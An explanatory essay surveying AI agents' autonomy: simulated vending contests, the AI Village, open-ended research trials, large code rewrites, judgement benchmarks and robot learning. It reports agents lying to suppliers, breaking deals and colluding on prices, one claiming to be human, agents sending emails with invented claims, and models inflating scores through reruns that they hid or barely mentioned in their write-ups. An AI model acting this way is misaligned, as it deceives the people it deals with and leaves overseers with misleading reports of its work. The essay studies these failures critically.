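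In July Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines and let them email each other. Claude Opus 5 won with an average balance of $11,182, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports. This was a different contest, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Opus 5 also lied to suppliers and broke 11 agreements, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). It signed price-fixing deals with its rivals while secretly lowering its own prices. A month earlier, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) had described another Claude model rationalizing its own misconduct.

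Those broken agreements were deliberate, so they don't show that the agent lost track of its commitments. But a real shop that behaved this way would lose its suppliers and might be breaking the law, so the scores probably overstate how well these models would run one. Running the simulated vending machine is also repetitive, and the agent can soon tell from its bank balance whether a plan is working.

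In Anthropic's *Project Vend* in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed the stock and set the prices for a shop in the company's San Francisco office, which consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad. Claude lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For a second phase later that year, Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent software for keeping customer records, and opened machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as this phase went on, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles. Because Anthropic changed the models and the tools together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

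A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did worse. Futurism reports that the agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business, even though a second agent acted as its chief executive. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger shops. One agent, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and closes its own business deals, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Sales alone don't show whether the shop makes a profit.

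### The AI Village

Since April 2025 a research group called AI Digest has run the AI Village, where agents from several companies work on open-ended goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports 16 goals and 19 models in the first nine months, with 20 to 80 hours for each goal. The Village later grew to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

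The first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as possible for it. AI Digest records that four agents raised $1,984 in 38 days. In 2026 the group repeated the goal with far more capable models, which raised $510. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to reduced human involvement. In 2025 viewers gave most of the money and used the chat to prod and help the agents. By 2026 the chat was closed to humans, fewer people were watching, and the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

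The comparison suggests that the 2025 total depended a lot on human help. It doesn't show that the newer models are worse at fundraising, and they did build several websites, a promotional video and a quiz.

The typical failures have changed too. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 hallucinated a contact list of 93 people and convinced every other agent that it existed, which wasted more than eight hours. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as if it were trapped for two weeks, when it was only clicking in the wrong place. The agents also spent two weeks on an experiment about human trust. They got 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then found they had left out the conditions they meant to compare. By the end of the year, newer models stayed on task and recovered from setbacks, and Claude Opus 4.5 worked nearly twice as fast as Sonnet 3.7.

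Tekofsky also noticed that agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. This was still happening in 2026. During the second fundraiser, Claude Opus joined a small blogging site for agents and wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. GPT-5.4 kept searching the Village's history for news, which Tekofsky compares to refreshing a mailbox. While working on another goal, the agents decided to train a model to be their leader. Such training normally takes hundreds or thousands of examples. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* reports that the agents used 35, although a language model could easily have written more.

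The Village is an uncontrolled experiment, and weaker agents sometimes distract stronger ones. Distraction probably doesn't explain most of the agents' problems, because a single agent typically did about as well as the whole group when AI Digest gave it a few of the same goals.

### Research with no answer to check against

Research is a better test of self-direction than running a shop, because a researcher has to decide which experiments are worth running and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. One was about the structure of language models' personas, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

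Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for running experiments, and access to the open web. It could hand work to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. Without human help, the agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty cloud machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The researchers who reviewed the two resulting papers said the agents' opening ideas resembled their own, but they rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

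The agents' problems began when early results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With about 110 hours left before the original deadline, it stopped exploring and wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals gave no advantage. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

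AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same weaknesses. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims until the papers were honest but uninteresting. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. It covered only two questions. The graders had already chosen their own way of answering those questions, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the agents' own reviewer rejected the papers too, so prejudice against AI is unlikely to explain the result.

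Epoch AI's test relied much less on opinion. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch chose a recent human invention, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its past mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the method, 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each and asked them to invent a training technique that improved on a strong existing one.

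On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its technique slowed training down, and part of its score came from rerunning almost identical training until it got a better result by chance. Epoch corrected for both and put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 also reran its training this way, and its technique brought no real improvement.

Both models knew that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up didn't mention them. In Kirgis's study, the agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no significant cheating. This may be because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score, while Kirgis's mostly had to defend a paper.

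Epoch then tried newer models that had probably read about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of that method. Fable 5.1 also started to build it, but gave up after several bad experiments because it couldn't tell that the fault lay in its experiments rather than in the method. The agents in Kirgis's study may have made the same mistake when they dropped their first ideas so quickly.

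Letting agents choose the question doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents picked their own topics and produced five papers, which two AI models reviewed. The reviewers gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 2.6 and 2.0 for generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. AI reviews are weak evidence, but in Kirgis's study they were more lenient than the human experts, so these scores may be too high.

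### The longest successes

Despite these failures, AI has completed some very large programming jobs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner, who created the programming tool Bun, describes working alone to supervise Claude as it moved Bun's 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days. At nearly 49,000 lines a day, there was far more code than anyone could read carefully, so the project depended on automatic checks.

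GitHub used agents to rebuild the software behind Copilot, its coding assistant. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), in the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that one engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. He estimated that the rebuild would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Similarly, *Fermat's Last Theorem, verified by AI in 11 days* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude agents turned the theorem's proof into code that a computer can check, a job that people had expected to take years.

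| Project | Size | Duration | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,000 lines of the original code | 11 days | The decision to switch languages, a working original, one engineer's supervision |
| Copilot's agent software | More than 800,000 lines of new code | About three and a half months | The decision to rebuild, an existing product, an engineer backed by a team, about $120,000 for AI |
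| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | 11 days | The theorem and decades of human mathematics behind its proof |

In each case, people defined success before the agents began. A programmer can run the old and new versions of Bun on the same input and compare the results, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The agents still had to divide up an enormous job and keep its parts consistent, which is much of what makes long projects hard, but they didn't have to decide whether the rewrite was a good idea.

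Agents have also built things without an original to copy. Kirgis and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 built an iPhone app and released it without help. OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna. Sol chose the training settings and processors and ran the training script from a brief prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim. Sol did useful work with little instruction, but it followed an established process. When Epoch asked the same model to invent a better process, it achieved only 15% of the gain humans achieved.

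Operations that agents run continuously are harder to find. In *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, Zinner (2026) counted an operation if an agent held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that outsiders could inspect. Only a handful of websites qualified. Companies may run others privately, so this count shows more about what they publish than about what agents can do. A machine had done much of the routine work at Zinner's own newsletter for six months, but he still decided what to publish and took responsibility for it.

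### Which failures have shrunk

Newer models have improved much more on some causes of these failures than on others. They have improved most at keeping track of context. The o3 model used to invent placeholder data and later forget it was fake, while recent agents can keep a simulated shop running for a year. Epoch AI tests whether models get better at a complicated board game by playing it repeatedly. Kirgis and colleagues note that several leading models from earlier in 2026 did not improve over 30 games, even with a place to write down lessons. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially, and that they do so within ten games.

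This suggests that models are now better at using their own experience within a job, but a few games involve much less to remember than several months of work. Over six days, the research agents still lost track of rules they had acknowledged at the start. Both exceeded the page limit, which alone would have disqualified their papers, and one never used the paid review the researchers had given it.

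Self-checking has improved more narrowly. In Kirgis's study, helper agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught every case, though the researchers had told it to check. The agents' reviewers also found most of the real weaknesses in the papers. But the reviewers listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents, which gave them all similar weight, were better at noticing faults than at recognising when one should change the plan.

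Newer models have also become more inventive on tasks with a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image-recognition network as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted existing settings, such as the length of training, while Fable introduced new ideas. There is less sign of progress on tasks without a clear score. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it ran tests that were too small and contributed nothing new, as the earlier agents had. It did find some realistic data, which the earlier agents had used very little.

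Sol used its resources differently from the first agents, but no better. The first agents had left more than half of their model budget unspent. Sol spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its best one properly or writing the paper. A bigger budget would have helped Sol, but probably not the earlier agents. None of them judged well how much effort each part of the project deserved.

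Tests of research ability don't fully cover the newest models. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Epoch's follow-up tested stronger models, but they had probably already seen the answer. Testing Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra on an unpublished question would show whether models are also getting better at choosing a research direction.

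### Waiting for instructions

Much of the passivity of current AI systems comes from how engineers build them. The software that runs the model stops calling it once it gives a final answer, so a chatbot can't notice on Thursday that a customer hasn't replied. An engineer can change this in an afternoon by adding a timer that restarts the agent every hour with a prompt to check whether anything needs doing.

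Developers have good reasons to be cautious about letting AI act on its own initiative. When the AI Village asked agents to reduce poverty and promote a game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of them containing invented claims about partnerships with charities or the game's success. Most of the emails never reached anyone because the addresses didn't exist. AI Digest later told its agents not to send unsolicited messages. A company with millions of customers has a stronger reason to prefer an assistant that waits for instructions, even if it could build one that doesn't need them.

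But agents with permission to act often do so badly. In December 2025 each agent in the Village was told to choose its own goal. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) records that they first wrote elaborate reports on supposed computer bugs. They started building useful tools only after one of the Village's creators reminded them that most of these bugs were their own mistakes.

Some agents also stop early even when told to continue. In Kirgis's study, the researchers had encouraged one agent to use its remaining budget, but it declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. In a separate test of model training, researchers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. Stopping early may be a habit from training, in which models mostly attempt tasks with a definite end. If so, developers could probably train it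 away.

Kirgis and colleagues used a simpler method when they repeated the experiment with Sol. Whenever Sol stopped with time and money left, a program had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave Sol the review and restarted it. A person no longer had to restart the work, but the paper still had most of the earlier faults.

Present systems wait for instructions mostly because their developers built them that way. Even if an agent could start work unprompted, the school could not yet leave it in charge of its records until September. The agent could look for problems every morning and would probably find plenty to do, but someone would still have to check now and then whether any of that work was worth doing.

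## Whether judgement is improving as fast as checkable skills

Deciding which work is worth doing takes judgement, which nobody can score as quickly as a proof or a program. Todd thinks AI lags at tasks that need judgement but will catch up.

Whether he is right depends on how quickly models are improving at judgement, as well as how far behind people they are. They could be far behind but improving quickly, or only slightly behind but no longer improving. A single test score shows only the size of the gap. To measure the rate of improvement, researchers have to give the same test to models from different years.

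### Why reinforcement learning favours checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. For example, a model can write dozens of versions of a program that sorts customers' addresses, and a set of tests can show developers within a minute which ones work. At that rate, a thousand computers could score more than a million attempts a day.

Suppose a model writes a five-year strategy for a furniture maker that has to choose between opening shops and selling online. Five years later there is one score, and the firm can't go back and try the other plan. Its profits also depend on rents, whether a rival went bankrupt and whether the managers followed the plan. Even if the firm does well, the result doesn't show which of its thousands of decisions helped.

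Training on noisy scores takes more attempts. If one way of planning succeeds 55% of the time and another 45%, and a grader correctly tells success from failure with probability q, the difference between their average scores shrinks from 10 percentage points to 10 × (2q − 1). The number of attempts it takes to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so training needs about 1/(2q − 1)² times as many. That is four times as many if the grader is right 75% of the time, 25 times as many at 60%, and 100 times as many at 55%.

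For short programs, a developer might be able to afford that. For five-year strategies, even the original number of attempts was out of reach.

This partly supports Todd's view that tasks differ only in how hard they are to check, because random errors average out over enough attempts. Consistent errors do not average out, so if the grader gives higher scores to long, confident plans, more training will produce longer and more confident plans, whether or not they are good.

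The pattern of recent progress fits this account. Epoch AI points out that the fields where it found an acceleration, programming and mathematics, are ones that developers explicitly targeted. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, and suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of set-up. (It also had too little data from older models to be sure.)

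### Scoring work that has no test

Developers have several ways to quickly score work like the furniture maker's strategy. One is a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. An expert might check whether the plan covers how much cash it needs, how rivals are likely to respond and when the firm should give up. This takes minutes instead of the years needed to see results, but it measures only the quality of the written plan.

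A second model can cheaply apply the rubric to thousands of plans, but the developers then depend on that model's judgement, which can be poor. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Someone argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. The argument is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought".

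The objection is bad because the first premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is in the second premise, which makes her an authority on what people ought to do. Three experts gave the objection 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9. If developers had used Opus 4 as a grader, they would have trained other models to make the same mistake.

Developers can also learn from experts' preferences. They show experts pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a separate network, called a reward model, to predict the choice. A common formula for the probability that an expert prefers answer A to answer B is

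P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores the reward model gives the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. Once the scores fit the experts' choices, the reward model can grade millions of new answers. At best it reproduces the experts' taste, including any mistakes they share.

### How far models are behind

For their November report, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks whose results people had to judge. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful, for example if it was competent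 but METR had no reason to run it. On this task, it is clearer that models improved over the year than how far they still have to go.

METR's earlier tests also found that judgement lagged behind technical skill. In a June progress report, METR (2026) found that agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. The same month, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, which solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve, but on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information.

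In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can pick the better of two research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons where the researchers were strongly confident, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

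Guessing would give 50%, so Fable 5 covered a little over a third of the distance from guessing to human agreement. With only 92 pairs, luck could shift its score by about ten points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test also measured only agreement with the researchers, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. If the researchers share a fashion, a model with better judgement could score lower for ignoring it. Even in the cases where people felt surest, they agreed only 77% of the time, which suggests that there isn't much of a standard to learn from.

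The Aunt Dahlia argument comes from LMCA, a benchmark meant to provide a firmer standard. People can often agree on whether an objection to utilitarianism is good, even though nobody can look up whether utilitarianism is true. Cooper and colleagues therefore collected 951 critiques of positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects. Experts rated each critique on criteria including how central the point it attacked was, how well it attacked that point, whether its claims were correct and how clear it was.

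This worked fairly well. After the experts discussed a sample of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained. In one case they agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. The discussions took seven or eight hours of meetings, so such labels require much more expert time than running a program's tests.

When two experts rated the same critiques on a scale from 0 to 1, the second expert's ratings differed from the first's by an average of 0.139, while GPT-5's differed from the first's by 0.208. Those figures are from 2025, but models still rated philosophical arguments less well than people did in METR's November tests, according to Newsroom America. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) has since combined LMCA with two similar tests, because much of the planning people hope AI will do about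 its own risks lacks practical feedback.

### Designing a study and choosing the question

Judgement is probably several skills. A researcher, for example, has to choose a question and then work out which experiments would answer it, and models have become much better at the second part.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured judgement on its own by giving models eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data, without letting them write code. The model described each experiment, a fixed second model ran it, and the first model decided what to try next. Each attempt had 40 hours of processor time. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt at each problem from 24 human experts, who worked under the same conditions.

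The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses processor time. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model gets a multiplier of 2. The best model, Opus 5.5, averaged 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it is already ahead of the experts on this part of research judgement. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the human ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 gets its results differently from the strongest experts. Those experts began by measuring how much a result varied when they repeated the experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented method, though none of the human submissions did either.

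Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a well-known paper by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they usually preferred the designs of models released in 2026. The older models mostly proposed comparing states that adopted a policy with states that didn't. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which similar places were treated differently because of chance or an arbitrary rule.

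The graders still found the models' *questions* substantially less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good, and Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political question is a target a model could optimize for. If it isn't, developers can't use these preferences as a training score, and it is hard to say what the models are failing at.

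### How fast they are catching up

Todd thinks AI is "just a couple of years behind" on hard-to-check tasks, and philosophical argument is one of his main examples. He calculates that models will match experts on LMCA in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. Early results from Cooper and colleagues show rapid improvement.

| Model | Version | Average distance from expert's ratings | Ranking error |
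|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.365 | 0.146 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.321 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.236 | 0.094 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.080 |

Ranking error measures how often a model puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with more weight on clear-cut cases. Random ratings give an error of 0.173. Most critiques in the collection are weak, so a model could reduce its average distance just by marking more harshly, but that wouldn't reduce its ranking error.

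The average distance fell by 0.154 in that year, leaving GPT-5 about 0.07 worse than a second expert. At that rate, models would have caught up in early 2026. They were still behind in November, and Todd forecasts parity more than a year after that. Progress has therefore probably slowed since 2025, unless later versions of the test are harder, as Cooper and colleagues intended. Slower progress near expert level would not be surprising, because the Aunt Dahlia kind of mistake is harder to remove than a failure to follow the argument at all.

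Todd also argues that skill at checkable tasks carries over to less checkable ones. LMCA gives this mixed support. Newer models were better judges of arguments, but turning on extended reasoning in the same model made little difference and sometimes worsened its ratings. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this reasoning mostly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't transfer. Developers may have trained it more broadly since 2025.

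His evidence from professional work is more recent. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks on the company Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal work. By November, GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said that agents were doing in hours or days what people with advanced finance degrees used to do in weeks or months.

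These are real gains on work that used to need professionals. But a legal benchmark needs a way to mark answers, so it probably leaves out the advice that is hardest to judge, such as whether a client should settle. Griffin was describing analysis, and his firm still has to decide what to buy. Todd also mentions that books with substantial AI-generated text now bring in about 10% of book revenue, but that figure reflects sales more than judgement.

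Besides creative writing, Todd says research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. TASTE and LMCA test those two skills, so the skills he lists cover much of what people mean by judgement.

How fast research taste is improving depends heavily on the measure. Since December 2025, the efficiency multiplier of the leading models in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests has doubled about every 3.0 months, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results, ignoring processor time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result early, but are improving much more slowly at reaching a better one, which matters more to anyone with enough time and computing power.

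Jaffe and Sherburn also ran an experiment that separates how far judgement lags behind checkable skills from how fast it is improving. On four of their problems, they hid the scoring method and told the models only that a score existed, so the models had to decide what counted as progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models were roughly half as efficient without a visible score, but the newer one was still about eight or nine times as efficient as the older one.

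Todd's view predicts this. Without a score, models fell further behind, but progress from one model to the next looked no slower. But four problems are too few to be sure even of the drop, and the models were still given the problem to solve. No comparable trend exists for choosing the problem. The clearest recent results on that are Fable 5's 60% and the weak questions in political science.

### Judgements that time can score

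Forecasts are harder to check than a program with tests but easier to check than a five-year strategy. Nobody can score a forecast on the day it is made, but eventually the event happens or it doesn't. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives a merger an 80% chance of going ahead scores 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and over many forecasts people do best by giving their honest probabilities.

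Developers can sometimes test forecasts without waiting for the event. They can ask a model whose training text ends in 2024 about 2025 and score thousands of its forecasts at once, provided the answers haven't leaked into its training. The share-price experiment described earlier worked on a similar principle. Being able to test against past events makes forecasting much easier to train than strategy, because a share price moves the same way whatever the model forecasts, while a firm never finds out what a different strategy would have brought.

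*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took, but did far worse on the specific approaches. A high score shows that a model can predict what researchers will work on, but not that it knows what they should work on. A brilliant idea that no researcher published in 2026 would count as a miss.

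Jaffe and Sherburn tested forecasting more directly, by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Each model could read the description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. Jaffe and Sherburn measured its error relative to the typical change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would match the previous one gave an error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster could not get below about 0.211, because repeating an experiment gives slightly different results.

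Models have closed about half of the gap between those two figures, and their error falls by about 0.05 a year. If that trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. That is slow compared with the efficiency multiplier from the same research problems, which doubles every three months.

Models can evidently become very good at experimental research without being good at predicting the results, because they can run an experiment, look at the score and try something else. A company director choosing a strategy or a surgeon choosing an operation can't do that, so prediction matters much more in their work. On this evidence, it is the part of judgement that is improving most slowly.

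## Whether AI can build physical infrastructure

A contractor can't pour ten foundations, see which ones crack and keep the best. Building also takes manual skill, and robots' dexterity has improved far more slowly than language models' ability to do mathematics.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to make one see and move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and only seems difficult because people aren't very good at it. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence linked a set of tests to the paradox and called them the "Robot Olympics". The events included making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out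 and getting through a door.

### Why robots learn slowly

Developers trained language models on text that people had already written. Nobody had kept a similar record of physical details such as how hard an electrician squeezes a connector, so robotics companies have to make their own data. The usual method is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance while a computer records the robot's camera images and movements.

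Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes how slow this is. For an early system called RT-2, Google built three test kitchens and bought 13 robots. In 17 months, its staff recorded a little over 130,000 demonstrations, or about 20 per robot per day. If each one took 50 steps of eight numbers, the whole collection held about 52 million numbers. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens of text, nearly 6,000 times as many. (The camera images hold much more information, but it was the movements that were in short supply.)

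Reinforcement learning is also far slower for robots than for software. A robot that takes two minutes to fold a shirt can make at most 720 attempts in a day, and someone has to unfold the shirt between attempts.

Developers can train robots much faster in simulation, but the simulator has to get friction, weight and bending right. An robotic excavator that has practised only with simulated dry sand may be badly wrong about wet clay, which sticks to the bucket. *VLaRL* (2026) describes one way to limit such errors, which is to leave a trained robot model unchanged and use simulation to train a second, smaller network that corrects its movements. On real robots handling unfamiliar objects, success at pushing blocks rose from 16 attempts out of 40 to 23. Success at stacking cups rose from 22 to 25, which could easily be luck. Practice in simulation evidently helps, but the robots still failed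 about four times in ten.

Mistakes on a building site are also expensive, and some, such as cutting through a gas main, do harm that can't be undone. Builders therefore can't let robots learn by trial and error on the jobs where the robots most need practice.

### From a camera image to a movement

Most of the new robots run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023, was the first model given that name. Its developers started with a language model that could already interpret pictures, then trained it on the kitchen demonstrations.

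In Lee's example of the loop, the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. The model received the instruction and a camera image and produced a short string of numbers that specified the gripper's position, its angle and how far to open it. The robot moved its arm a few inches, took a new picture and sent it to the model with the same instruction. A task could take dozens of rounds. None of the robot demonstrations had involved Taylor Swift, so the model had to combine information about her from the internet with what it had learned about moving cans.

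*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a much more capable model that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. The model has two main parts. The larger one, with about four billion weights, processes the instruction and images from up to four cameras, including some from the previous few seconds. The smaller one, with 860 million, uses the result to refine random numbers, in five steps, into a chunk of 50 commands for the robot's joints. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot performs only the first 15 or 25 commands before the model produces a new chunk from fresh images, which lets the robot react if the shirt slips.

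In training, the developers adjust the weights to increase the average value of

log π(a | o, C)

where o is the recent camera images and joint positions, C is the instruction, and a is the chunk of movements that followed in the recording. π(a | o, C) is the probability that the model gives to those movements. This is much like training a language model to predict the next word, except that the model predicts what the operator's hands did next.

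A robot that learns by copying people can also copy slow or clumsy operators. If one person folds a shirt from the left and another from the right, a model trained on both may learn a useless average of the two. To address this, Ai and colleagues labelled the recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions include a request for a fast attempt of quality 5 with no mistakes. In one laundry experiment, adding worse recordings to the training data could harm a model trained without these labels, but a model trained with them kept improving.

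The labels also let the developers use the results of reinforcement learning. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence trained separate models to make espresso, build cardboard boxes and fold laundry by letting robots practise and favouring the attempts that went well. Ai and colleagues added recordings of those robots to π0.7's training data. The single general model succeeded about as often as each specialist, and was faster at building boxes and folding the harder laundry.

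### How robots do in unfamiliar places

Building sites differ from one another and change every day, so a robot has to work in places it has never seen. In September 2026 the company Figure tested whether its humanoid robots could do this with a new model, Helix 2.5. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set the robots to work without any new training. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) at chores such as folding towels and making beds. The same robots with the same task data, but without Figure's broad pretraining, succeeded in 9% of attempts.

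Figure ran the test itself, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. That denial seems too strong, since the comparison with 9% isolates the effect of the pretraining. But the model still failed at nearly half its jobs, which is too often for a builder to use it.

The π0.7 model did better, but in easier conditions. Ai and colleagues report that its success rate was often above 90% on tasks from its training, and 60% to 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. In one test, it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which the company had no laundry recordings, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators controlling the same arms remotely succeeded 80.6% of the time. They averaged 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with those arms.

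This is an impressive match, but the people were controlling an awkward machine. They would almost never fail to fold a shirt with their own hands. The speed figures are similarly limited because Ai and colleagues compare π0.7 with the company's earlier robots, not with people. The robot took up to five minutes to do new kitchen tasks, such as putting a sweet potato in an air fryer, that would take most people well under a minute.

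Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when staff simply told the robot to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, it made a few false starts and finished only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The developers then used those spoken instructions to train a second model to give them automatically, after which the robot could do the whole task alone. This required no new teleoperation, so a person could teach the robot just by talking.

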